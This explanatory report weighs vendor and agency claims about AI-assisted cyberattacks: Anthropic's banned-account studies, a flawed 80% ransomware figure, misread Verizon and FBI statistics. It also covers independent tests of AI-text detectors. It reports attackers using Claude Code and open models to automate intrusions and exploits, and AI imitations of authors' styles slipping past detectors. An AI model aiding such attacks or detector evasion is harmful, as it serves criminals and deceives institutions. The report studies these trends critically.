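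If Epoch AI's lag held for the newest models, a downloadable model as capable as Mythos Preview would have been due in October or November 2026, and one as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would follow around the middle of 2027. Jack Clark of Anthropic had predicted that Chinese models would take 12 to 18 months to match Mythos Preview, so this seller's warning may have been too mild. But AISI cautions that the past gap doesn't show whether open models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

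Open models can already help attack real software. Epoch AI reported in October that one such model, GLM 5.3, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. Faster patching may help attackers too, because every published fix reveals where a flaw was.

### Who sees the attacks

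In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign whose operators had used its Claude Code software to carry out many stages of their attacks with little human direction. Some security professionals dismiss reports like this as marketing. Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem* argues that dismissing them leaves organizations unprepared. Only the company that runs a model can see what attackers ask it to do, so a security team that ignores every seller also ignores most of the evidence about how attackers use AI.

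Forrester concedes the point about motive: "It is marketing, and we can’t forget that." Distrust is a major obstacle to selling AI to businesses, and the reports are meant to show that the AI developer noticed the misuse and stopped it. This motive biases the reports differently from those of a company selling only protection. An AI developer wants to look in control, so its reports will tend to cover attacks it caught and leave out those it missed.

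Forrester has its own stake, since it sells research and advice to security chiefs. It suggests they use the reports as "ammo" to get bigger budgets. That may be good advice if the reports are right, but it means a threat claim can pass from an AI company to an analyst, then to a security chief, and then to a board. Everyone before the board gains if the board believes the claim.

A study by three Anthropic employees illustrates the kind of evidence that only a seller can provide. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched what each account had done to a standard catalog of attack techniques. About two-thirds of the accounts had used Claude to develop malware, but only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others inside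 a victim's network). The share of accounts that they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

Outsiders could not have collected these data and cannot easily check them. Anthropic chose accounts it had enough detail about and designed the risk score itself. The score measures how worrying the misuse looks, not whether the attack succeeded. Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain part of the rise. The 6.5% figure is easier to trust than the jump to 56%, because it needs no scoring formula and makes the danger look smaller.

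A seller that sees some attacks closely may still know little about attacks in general. Anthropic sees people who misuse Claude, and Darktrace sees what happens on its customers' networks, but neither can tell from this alone what share of all attacks involve AI. Verizon used some of Anthropic's results in its 2026 report on data breaches, so a pattern that appears in both companies' publications may not have two independent sources.

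AI companies may also be seeing less of what attackers do with AI. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says that attackers now rely on "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). When attackers run an open model on their own computers, no AI company sees their instructions.

Government agencies can serve as a check on sellers. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks. Uren (2026) agreed in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, a commentary on the warning. Such agencies sell no products, but they compete for budgets. When the UK's NCSC warned in November of an unprecedented rise in incidents,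 it also set out plans for two AI defense programs with combined funding of £130 million. Its warning deserves more weight than a vendor's, though a skeptic could reasonably ask to see the evidence behind it.

### Attacks that nobody recognizes as AI

Sellers can also argue that published counts of AI-assisted attacks are too low, because victims often can't tell that AI was involved. Guru and colleagues' findings support this. Most of the misuse they saw took place before an attack reached its victim, while the attacker was writing or disguising malware. The victim finds only the finished program, which may look no different from one a person wrote. The NCSC says the automated attacks it has seen exploited no new kinds of weakness, so the point of entry doesn't reveal the use of AI either.

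But the NCSC also says that current AI attack tools are noisy and easy to detect. Investigators may therefore be less likely to miss a fully automated attack than one in which AI only helped write the code.

A bigger problem for the sellers' argument is that victims who can't recognize AI may also blame it for attacks that didn't use it. The consulting firm BCG surveyed about 300 security leaders, and 89% reported AI-enabled attacks on their companies in the past year. If AI is as hard to recognize as sellers say, some of those answers must be guesses.

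Suppose 20 of every 100 attacks involve AI and victims recognize 6 of them. If victims also blame AI for 8 of the 80 ordinary attacks, they report 14 AI attacks, 6 fewer than the true number. If they blame AI for 32 ordinary attacks, they report 38, nearly twice the true number. In general, victims overcount when they wrongly blame AI more often than they fail to notice it. It seems quite possible that they do so after a year of headlines about AI hackers.

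Counts that require technical proof of AI use are probably too low, while opinion surveys could err in either direction. A seller who says that victims can't recognize AI attacks shouldn't also cite a survey of victims as proof of how common such attacks are.

### When a false alarm is worth it

A warning can be worth heeding even if the attack probably won't happen. A precaution pays for itself on average if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents, which is *p* × *L* × *e* in the earlier payment model. For example, a $20,000 precaution that halves the expected loss from a $2 million attack is worth buying if the chance of an attack is above 2%. A company should therefore act on an honest warning of a 4% chance, even though no attack will happen 24 times out of 25. Critics who count only the warnings that didn't come true will judge sellers too harshly.

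The time defenders need to prepare strengthens the argument. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for that preparation. Replacing old systems or tightening access can take months, so a company that waits until attack counts rise may have used up that time. The NCSC acted on similar reasoning in its November warning. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had seen a surge in the discovery of software flaws but not yet a matching rise in attackers exploiting them.

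Buying protection against an unlikely threat is reasonable when missing the threat would do far more harm than a false alarm. But that doesn't justify overstating how likely the threat is. A seller who says 20% when the evidence supports 4% has inflated the threat, even though the buyer was right to want some protection.

To be informative, a warning must also be much more likely before a year with an attack than before a year without one. Suppose a company has a 5% chance of a serious attack in a given year. If a vendor warns before 95% of the years with an attack and 90% of the years without one, its warning should raise the company's estimate only from 5% to about 5.3%. If another vendor warns before 80% of the years with an attack and 10% of the years without one, its warning should raise the estimate to about 30%. Vendors that publish an alarming report every year resemble the first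 one, however sincere they are. And as Axelsson noted about intrusion alarms, people who hear too many false ones stop paying attention to them.

Even a correct warning may not justify buying the seller's product. The NCSC says that established good practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen AI attackers do. A company that believes the warning might do best to install updates and remove forgotten passwords before buying any product marketed as AI.

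The argument that missing a threat does more harm than raising a false alarm applies poorly to AI-text detectors. It may well hold for a bank, which can lose more by missing a fraudulent call than by questioning a genuine customer. But for a teacher, accusing an honest student is usually worse than missing an AI-written essay, so the same reasoning favors treating a detector's flags with caution.

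### What false claims cost a seller

Defenders of the industry also point out that sellers want repeat business. There is some evidence that buyers are becoming choosier. BCG reports that most security chiefs have already reduced the number of vendors they use in 18 of the 24 product categories it tracks. Vendors that have disappointed their customers would be obvious ones to drop.

According to BCG, though, mature organizations cut vendors mostly to reduce complexity, and the rest mostly to save money. Relying on fewer vendors could even protect those that remain, since a company that buys most of its security from one supplier will find it hard to leave. BCG also writes that "many companies overpromise" on products that make little real use of AI and don't improve results, so any market penalty for overpromising has not ended it.

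Public tests are probably a better check on sellers' claims. OpenAI, which also sells security tools, rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level on its own scale of danger, and AISI's results on Zero Energy supported that warning. Public tests can also help the makers of good detectors, because a bad detector is unlikely to do well when a group such as Epoch AI tests it on new texts.

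Tests work best on claims about what a model or detector can do today. They can't show how many attacks used AI last year, and buyers can check a forecast only after they have signed the contract. A seller's good record in public tests is therefore a much better reason to trust its next performance claim than to trust its estimate of how common the danger is.

### Why capability and attacks can diverge

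People who trust sellers' warnings can point to how fast AI's abilities have grown, while those who think sellers exaggerate can point out that attacks have not risen nearly as fast. The events of 2026 show that both are right about the facts.

| 2026 | What AI could do | What attackers did |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Mythos Preview took over an undefended simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts | In the year to March, 6.5% of the banned accounts in Anthropic's study had used Claude to spread inside a network |
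| Summer to September | AI agents reached real systems during tests | Software makers issued fixes at a record rate, but attacks did not rise comparably |
| November to December | Two models took over a better-secured simulated network in every completed run | The NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September |

Attackers will use a model's hacking abilities only if they can get the model and expect it to work better than their current methods. In 2026 developers restricted their most capable hacking models, and many attackers had little need for them. Forrester notes that attackers rarely need new methods for a successful breach, because old tricks such as impersonating someone in authority often work well enough. Real companies also have defenders, unlike AISI's simulated ones, and investigators need time to find an attack and work out how it happened.

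On November 3, the NCSC said it had not seen exploitation rise in step with the discovery of flaws. Three weeks later, it reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements can be true if many of the attackers would have struck anyway and had merely switched to AI tools, because the share of attacks that use AI can then grow quickly while the total hardly changes. A vendor could truthfully report a sharp rise in AI attacks to a customer whose risk had barely changed.

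The future of AI-assisted attacks depends on which obstacle matters most. If attackers have mainly lacked access to good models, these attacks should keep rising as open models catch up, roughly half a year behind each advance at the frontier. If they have mainly lacked a reason to change methods that work, better models should make less difference until defenders block the easy methods. The rise since September fits the first explanation better, but the description "a marked rise" includes no figure, and three months is a short time in which to see a trend.

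## Checking the published figures on AI threats

Unlike the NCSC, many organizations have published figures on how common or costly AI-assisted attacks are. Several of the most repeated figures are based on counts of real events, but the link to AI comes from a label, a headline or a victim's guess.

### The 80% ransomware figure

Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) wrote that in 2023 and 2024 "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". Two of the four authors were from MIT's business school, MIT Sloan, and the other two worked at Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk.

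The 80.8% figure comes from a table of eight ransomware gangs that the authors label as AI users. They added up all the attacks by these gangs, 2,272, and divided by a total of 2,811. The calculation does not depend on whether AI played a part in any particular attack, so a gang that once used a chatbot to edit a ransom note would have all its attacks counted.

The figure doesn't even show the eight gangs' share of all ransomware. Siegel and colleagues call 2,811 the total number of ransomware events recorded in 2023 and 2024, but it matches the 2024 column of another table in their paper, and that table covers only ten gangs.

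| Gang | Attacks in 2023 | Attacks in 2024 | Counted toward the 80.8%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 1,151 | 815 | Yes |
| RansomHub | 117 | 548 | Yes |
| Play | 344 | 340 | No |
| Akira | 250 | 314 | Yes |
| Medusa | 145 | 199 | No |
| BlackBasta | 223 | 189 | Yes |
| ALPHV | 346 | 155 | Yes |
| Cactus | 102 | 93 | Yes |
| DragonForce | 39 | 84 | Yes |
| Funksec | 34 | 74 | Yes |
| **Total** | **2,751** | **2,811** | |

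The 80.8% figure is therefore eight gangs' share of the attacks by ten gangs, and it excludes attacks by every other gang. The heading of the ten-gang table also describes all ten as associated with AI. By that label the AI share would be 100%, because the table includes only gangs labeled as AI users.

The same table contradicts the paper's account of the trend. Siegel and colleagues describe "a dramatic surge in ransomware attacks", but the ten gangs' total rose by only 2% from 2023 to 2024. The eight gangs' share fell from 82.2% to 80.8%, which by the paper's method would mean that AI became slightly less important in ransomware that year.

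The figure depends heavily on a few labels. If LockBit did not use AI, for example, it drops from 81% to 52%. The paper cites one source for each of the eight gangs, plus a Microsoft post and a GitHub list for a longer table of groups that it says use AI. For LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and BlackBasta, the source is a US government overview of the gang. For Akira, it is a web page whose title describes the gang as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is weak support for counting 314 attacks in 2024. Only the source for Funksec has a title that describes a gang already using AI. The pages may contain evidence that isn't in their titles, but if Funksec's label were the only correct one, the share would be 2.6%.

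Two well-known security researchers publicly criticized the paper. Kevin Beaumont wrote that it gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI, and that this was untrue of many groups he monitors, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). Marcus Hutchins complained that the paper never explained how it determined that a gang used AI. He had also tracked many of the gangs and said they did not use it.

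Neither man can rule out that a gang member asked a chatbot for help with code, since such use leaves few traces. But the paper needed to support its claim that AI drives the attacks.

Hutchins also pointed out that several of the groups had stopped operating before 2023, one of them before the first GPT model existed. This criticism applies to the paper's examples more than to its headline figure. The paper describes older ransomware such as Maze and Conti as AI-powered, along with WannaCry and NotPetya, two pieces of malware from 2017. But all eight gangs counted in the 80.8% have attacks listed for 2024.

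MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". It also gave its blog post about the study a more neutral title, according to Techzine. Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that ransomware gangs are using AI more, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare. These points are much more modest than the paper's subtitle, "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven". He promised an updated version, but none seems to have appeared.

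Critics also saw a possible conflict of interest. Techzine reports that two MIT professors sit on the board of Safe Security, which funds the collaboration. The paper's cover identifies the two authors who worked for the company but doesn't mention the board seats or the funding. In its advice to defenders, the paper cites Safe Security's website on the benefits of automated risk assessment. These ties are a reason to check the paper carefully, though its arithmetic is wrong regardless of who funded it.

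By then the figure had spread. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) wrote on a security news site that AI had "powered" more than 2,272 attacks, and added, "This statistic isn't theoretical". The paper behind the figure is slightly more careful in places, attributing the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI". The stronger wording comes from its title and executive summary, the parts busy readers are most likely to see.

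### The "first" AI ransomware

In August 2025, a few months after the MIT paper came out, the antivirus company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, a program it called PromptLock. This announcement and the paper's claim that AI drove more than 2,000 attacks in 2024 can both be true only if they use different definitions. ESET meant ransomware that has a language model write parts of the attack as it runs, while Siegel and colleagues counted any attack by a gang they believed to use AI.

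PromptLock was a research project at New York University. According to Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*, an ESET researcher had mistakenly thought it was "in the wild", meaning criminals were using it. ESET replied that its findings "remain valid" because the samples were still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

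ESET was right that such a program existed, and the university described its study as an early warning. But PromptLock doesn't count as an attack, because it had no known victims. The original announcement looks like an honest error, since ESET had found a real sample and misjudged where it came from. Continuing to call it a "case" after learning its origin is harder to defend, because many readers will take the word to mean an attack.

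### How 31% of breaches became AI breaches

Verizon, a telecommunications company that also sells security services, publishes a yearly study of data breaches that draws on almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensics firms. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Of the breaches caused by outsiders where Verizon could tell how the attackers first got in, 31% began with a software flaw, up from 20% the year before. That figure counts breaches whether or not anyone used AI, and Verizon doesn't estimate how many involved it.

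Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), made the point less clear. The company wrote that 31% of breaches start with "vulnerability exploitation in an AI world" and that software flaws had overtaken stolen passwords "at the same time that AI-detected vulnerabilities are in the news".

Journalists reported this coincidence as cause and effect. Reuters' *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026) opened by claiming that "AI-detected vulnerabilities" had surpassed stolen credentials. Healthcare Innovation's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Exploitation Now Leading Cause of Data Breaches, Verizon Report Finds* (2026) made the same mistake in its headline. Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) went further, claiming that AI had helped hackers exploit flaws in 31% of recent breaches.

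Three days after the press release, ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer emergency team, published the same claim in *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), citing Hackread. Its figure and a similar one in a Reuters story both came from misreadings of one press release, but a security chief who found one on a government site and the other in Reuters might reasonably think that two organizations had confirmed the claim.

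AI may have contributed to the rise from 20% to 31%, but Verizon reports changes that could explain much of the increase without AI. Its contributors track a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The median organization had 16 of these to fix in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. Organizations fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38%, and the median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Of the flaws that attackers exploited almost every day, 80% dated from before 2024, so attackers had had plenty of time to learn how to use them.

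Verizon's counting method also affects the claim that software flaws have overtaken stolen passwords. The company began tracking pretexting, in which an attacker tricks someone with an invented story, as a separate way in. This helped lower the share of breaches that began with stolen passwords to 13%, though that share would still have been only 16% under the old categories. Both figures cover only the first step of a breach. Attackers used stolen passwords at some point in 39% of breaches, which still put passwords ahead of software flaws.

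Other investigators found that software flaws became the most common way into systems much earlier. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, reports in *M-Trends 2026* (2026) that flaws ranked first for the sixth year running, at 32% of intrusions. They were therefore already the most common way in among Mandiant's cases before ChatGPT existed.

Vendors who commented on the Verizon figures for Hackread tended to find support for what they sell. An executive at Bugcrowd, which offers continuous security testing, warned that occasional tests cannot keep pace with attacks at machine speed. The head of Hoxhunt, which trains employees to spot scams, stressed the growing importance of "security culture". The earlier payment model predicts this pattern for smaller sellers, but two comments are very little evidence.

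### What banned Claude users were doing

Verizon did examine attackers' use of AI elsewhere in the report. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 users it had acted against for malicious hacking between March 2025 and February 2026. Fewer than 1% of them were rated high or critical risk.

Most users wanted AI to help with familiar attack methods. The median user sought help with about 15 techniques from a standard catalog. Verizon checked how many known hacking programs already used each technique, and the median was 55. Fewer than 2.5% of the techniques were rare, meaning that at most one known program used them. Verizon concluded that AI's main effect so far was to automate and scale up techniques that defenders already knew how to detect.

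Phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal passwords or install malware, is a useful test of whether AI assistance leads to more breaches. It made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, yet its share of breaches has barely changed in recent years and stayed at 16%. Better-written emails may not be fooling many more employees. Verizon notes that its report doesn't cover fraud against individuals, who may be easier to deceive.

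Another 32% of the AI-assisted techniques for gaining entry exploited software flaws, which Verizon calls concerning because breaches of that kind are growing. This is the report's best evidence for the journalists' reading. But the figure shows what banned Claude users wanted help with, and nobody has linked those users to the breaches Verizon counted.

Guru and colleagues found that the share at medium risk or higher rose to 56% over largely the same period, which makes Verizon's risk ratings less reassuring. Verizon groups low and medium risk together, and 99% of its users fall into that group, so a large shift from low to medium would not show up in its ratings. People can therefore quote the remaining 1% to calm a board or the 56% to argue for a bigger budget.

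The two sets of ratings may not be fully comparable. Verizon says Anthropic's ratings used signals such as the number of times its systems flagged a user, the user's technical skill, and the platform. Guru and colleagues combined the attacker's profile with how much the model contributed and how much harm the activity did or could do. They found that the choice of platform was unrelated to risk.

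The data are also getting old. They end before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and well before the rise that the NCSC reported in the fall. Verizon warned that its assessment might be obsolete by the time it was published. The 793 users are good evidence that most attackers who misused Claude in 2025 were doing familiar things, but weak evidence about what attackers can do with the models of late 2026.

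### The FBI's first count of AI fraud

The FBI collects complaints from victims of online crime, and its *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) was the first to count those that mentioned AI. According to PPC Land, 22,364 of the 1,008,597 complaints in 2025 mentioned AI, and they accounted for $893 million of the $20.877 billion in reported losses. That is 2.2% of complaints and 4.3% of losses.

The average complaint that mentioned AI involved a loss of about $39,900, nearly twice the overall average of $20,700. Much of this difference may reflect the type of scam rather than the use of AI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the AI losses came from investment scams. Investment scams cost victims $8.6 billion in total, so at least 92% of those losses had no recorded link to AI. Excluding investment scams, AI complaints account for only about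 2% of losses.

The FBI says its AI figures may be too low, and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the FBI's $893 million figure "a floor, not a ceiling". Fraud victims, like hacking victims, may not realize that AI was used, and many never file a complaint.

The count seems more likely to underestimate than overestimate how many scams involve AI, because so few complaints mention AI. If half of the 22,364 complaints were wrong about AI, the number would fall by about 11,200. But if only 5% of the other 986,233 complaints involved AI that the victim didn't notice or mention, the true number would be about 71,700, more than three times the count.

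The $893 million could still overstate the harm AI caused. A complaint can mention AI because a scammer promised profits from an AI trading program, even if he used no AI himself. Victims may also mistake a human impersonator's voice for an AI-generated one. And when a scammer did use AI, the figure includes the whole loss, although he might have taken most of the money without it. If all the scams behind the $893 million used AI but would have taken 80% of the money without it, AI would have caused about $179 million in losses.

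The FBI figure is therefore a reasonable minimum for reported fraud that victims associate with AI, but it is weak evidence of how much extra fraud AI has caused. It also doesn't show a trend, because there is no earlier count to compare it with. Next year's number will probably be higher even if fraud doesn't change, since more victims will know to mention AI.

### Why loss surveys err upward

Many estimates of cybercrime losses come from surveys, in which a few wrong answers can push the estimate up much further than they could pull it down. As Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley explained in 2011, a survey multiplies each answer to represent a whole population, and respondents can exaggerate a loss without limit but can't report one below zero. The FBI's count mostly avoids this problem.

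Suppose 1% of a country's 200 million adults lose $500 each to deepfake scams in a year, for a true total of $1 billion. A company surveys 1,000 adults, so each answer stands for 200,000 people. If the survey happens to include 10 victims and everyone answers correctly, it gives the right total.

If one person who lost nothing reports a loss of $50,000, perhaps because he misread the question or typed too many zeros, his answer alone raises the estimate by $10 billion, to $11 billion. Mistakes in the other direction can't offset this, because even if all 10 real victims forgot their losses, the estimate would fall by only $1 billion.

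Surveys also tend to overcount victims when victims are rare, for the same reason that a detector's flags are often wrong when few essays are AI-written. In a survey of 1,000 people that includes 10 real victims, if one victim forgets and 1% of the other 990 people say by mistake that they were victims, the survey finds about 19. That is nearly twice the true number, although about 99% of the answers are correct.

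Even if everyone answers accurately, a survey's estimate of total losses can be far off when a few people suffer most of them. If one adult in 10,000 loses $1 million and nobody else loses anything, the true total in a country of 200 million adults is $20 billion. A survey of 1,000 adults has about a 90% chance of including no victims, which would give an estimate of zero. If it includes one, the estimate is $200 billion, ten times too high.

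Most such surveys would therefore underestimate the losses, but the high results make news. If ten companies each run this survey, there is a 63% chance that at least one finds a victim. That company can publish its result in good faith, while those that found nothing have little to announce. Someone who reads only the published figures will think the danger is at least ten times as large as it is.

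The FBI adds up the losses people report without extrapolating from them, so a false claim of $50,000 adds only $50,000 to its total. The total leaves out victims who don't complain, but one careless answer can't be multiplied into billions of dollars in losses.

### Growth figures for phishing and deepfakes

Growth figures can change meaning as people repeat them. Siegel and colleagues write that AI-generated phishing emails have increased by more than 1,000% since 2022, citing a 2023 press release from SlashNext, an email security company. The title of the press release gives a 1,265% increase in phishing emails since the launch of ChatGPT. SlashNext presents the increase as a sign of crime "fueled by generative AI", but the figure is for phishing emails in general, and Siegel and colleagues applied it to AI-generated ones.

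An increase of 1,265% means that phishing became almost 14 times as common in less than a year. This is hard to reconcile with Verizon's finding that phishing's share of breaches barely moved. Spam filters may have stopped nearly all the extra emails, or SlashNext's count may have risen partly because the company gained customers or improved its software. The press release may describe SlashNext's data correctly and still be a poor guide to how much phishing there is.

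The paper's figure for deepfake fraud is even less well supported. Siegel and colleagues write that "phishing scams and deepfake-related fraud linked to AI" rose by 60% in 2024, but they name no source and don't say whether the increase refers to incidents, victims or money.

Even if the figure had a good source, readers could learn almost nothing about deepfakes from it, because it combines them with phishing. If there were 1,000 phishing scams and 10 deepfake frauds one year, and 1,616 phishing scams and no deepfake frauds the next, the combined total would rise by 60% even though deepfake fraud had disappeared. The total could also rise by 60% if deepfake fraud grew tenfold. A bank deciding whether to buy a deepfake detector would learn more from the number of fake calls it received last month.

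### How much schoolwork AI writes

Estimates of AI writing at school depend heavily on what people count. Turnitin's 2023 figure, 9.6% of submissions, came from its own detector, and a simple formula can correct such a figure for the detector's mistakes if the error rates are known. With *f* and *m* again as the false positive and false negative rates, the true share is

(share flagged − *f*) ÷ (1 − *m* − *f*).

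If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human writing, the limit Turnitin claimed, and missed 15% of AI writing, the true share was about 10%, close to the published figure. If it missed half of AI writing at the same false positive rate, the true share was nearly 18%. If it wrongly flagged 4% of human writing and still missed 15% of AI writing, the true share was only about 7%. The published figure could therefore be somewhat too high or much too low, depending on error rates that Turnitin was in the best position to know.

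Isley and colleagues' figure of 56% for applicants to a policy program looks far higher, but it counts people with at least one essay that was probably mostly AI-generated. Suppose, for illustration, that each applicant submitted five essays. If the 56% each had AI write only one, about 11% of all essays would be AI-written. If they had it write all five, the share would be 56%. If every essay had the same independent chance of being AI-written, a share of about 15% would produce the 56%.

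The two figures come from different groups of people and use different units, so they don't show that AI writing grew from about 10% to 56% in two years. The rise within the policy program is more convincing because Isley and colleagues also checked applications from before ChatGPT.

Neither figure shows how many students cheat. Some teachers allow AI, and Turnitin's detector cannot determine whether a student had permission. The policy program banned AI-written essays, so its figure comes closer to measuring rule-breaking, but applicants may behave differently from students doing weekly homework.

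Asking students directly has other problems. A survey that asks whether they use AI will overestimate AI-written work, because it includes students who only want a difficult idea explained. Asking whether they have handed in AI text as their own will probably produce an underestimate, because some will deny it. A single wrong answer distorts the result less than in a survey of fraud losses, where it can add billions to the total, because a student who wrongly admits to cheating adds only one to the count.

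## How accurate AI-text detectors are

Correcting a count like Turnitin's requires the detector's true error rates, but the advertised rates come from the sellers. The economist Brian Jabarian, who has tested several detectors, said in Chicago Booth Review's *Can You Catch AI-Written Reviews?* that any detector's web page will have a claim of 99% success, "and you have no way to know it" without running a test. Several groups that ran such tests in 2025 and 2026 found that the best detectors seldom flag human writing, but that the share of AI writing they catch varies greatly with how the text was produced.

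### What the makers claim

| Maker | Claimed false positive rate | False flags per million human texts, if true |
|---|---|---|
| Turnitin | Less than 1% | Up to 10,000 |
| GPTZero | 0.08% | 800 |
| Pangram | About 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

Turnitin's *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities* puts the false positive rate at less than 1% and adds, "if we say there's AI writing, we're very sure there is". Part of the evidence is Turnitin's own study, reported by THE Journal in 2023, of 800,000 academic papers written before ChatGPT. A sample that large would give the false positive rate to within about 0.02 percentage points, so Turnitin could have published a much more precise figure.

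Turnitin has also changed its detector since then. The release notes in its *AI writing detection model* list a February 2026 update meant to catch more AI text and a May update for Spanish. After the May update, existing reports kept their scores unless someone resubmitted the essay, so the same Spanish essay could score differently in April and June.

GPTZero's figure comes from its own benchmark, in which it also reports catching 99.60% of AI texts. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) collects these and other sellers' claims, then presents its own test.

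Pangram publishes its rate in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* and reasonably cautions that it varies with the kind of writing. The company's home page, *AI Detector*, advertises "99.9%+ Accuracy" and "3rd-Party Verified". A Pangram employee lists the outside evidence in Akinode (2025), *Third-Party Pangram Evaluations*, and the main item is Jabarian's test. Akinode also cites a University of Maryland study of AI writing in newspapers, but that study used Pangram as its measuring tool and Pangram took part in it, so it isn't an independent test of the detector.

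### Early failures and the Chicago test

AI-text detectors had a deservedly bad reputation in 2023. Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 of them that year and concluded that "available detection tools are neither accurate nor reliable", as quoted in Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector*. OpenAI released its own detector but soon withdrew it because it was so inaccurate, according to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near-perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals*.

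Liang and colleagues (2023) reported the most damaging result. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays, but the same detectors did far better on essays by American pupils. In *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, Do (2026), who runs an education technology company, blames these errors on the older method of measuring how predictable the words are.

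Two years later, Jabarian and Imas (2025) of the University of Chicago got much better results in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They took 1,992 human texts of six kinds, written before 2020, and had four models (Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4) each write a counterpart to each text. They then ran three commercial detectors and a free one on both the human and AI texts. The commercial detectors wrongly flagged few human texts of any kind, and did worst on short reviews.

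| Human texts | Average length | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel excerpts | 967 words | 0% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Résumés | 790 words | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| News articles | 460 words | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Blog posts | 199 words | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 words | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Amazon reviews | 80 words | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.7% |

Pangram, Originality.ai and GPTZero missed the most AI text in restaurant reviews written by Gemini, failing to flag 2%, 4.5% and 7% of them respectively. The free detector, which OpenAI built in 2020 to recognize a much older model, wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of human texts, depending on the kind of text.

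These figures overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector on each kind of text, using the same texts they then tested it on. Pangram's threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. A school can't tune a detector this way unless it already knows which essays are AI-written.

Jabarian and Imas also report results at fixed thresholds, which are closer to what a buyer would get. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged no human texts and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of AI texts, depending on the model. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, that is about 99% accuracy, which is excellent but below the 99.9% on Pangram's home page. GPTZero missed at most 2.9% of AI texts and flagged 0.7% of human texts, far more than the 0.08% it claims for a later version.

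Originality.ai's results changed the most. It had looked nearly as good as Pangram with a threshold that suited it. At this threshold, it flagged only 0.1% of human texts but missed 16% of the texts by GPT-4.1 and 37% of those by Claude Opus 4.

Jabarian had funding from two University of Chicago programs and from Google's cloud research program. Google makes Gemini but none of the four detectors. Both authors declared no conflicts of interest.

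### Epoch AI's test

Epoch AI tested newer versions of the three commercial detectors in June 2026. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words each, written before ChatGPT's release by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. The AI texts came from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Each model wrote two pieces for each author. For the first, Epoch AI showed the model five of the author's passages and asked for a new piece in the same style. For the second, Epoch AI gave it a short, plain prompt on the same topic, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". This produced 297 imitations and 297 plain texts. Epoch AI used each detector's verdict at its default setting, which avoids the Chicago study's problem with tuned thresholds.

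| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged, of 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 (4%) |
| Plain AI texts missed, of 297 | 0 | 2 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| Imitations missed, of 297 | 30 (10%) | 32 (11%) | 53 (18%) |
| Fiction imitations missed, of 99 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Blog imitations missed, of 99 | 4 | 6 | 19 |
| Scientific imitations missed, of 99 | 25 | 24 | 29 |

Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false flags were on fiction, so it wrongly labeled about one in ten passages by published fiction writers as AI-generated. An earlier Authors Guild test had found that both Originality.ai and Pangram reliably recognized human writing, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*.

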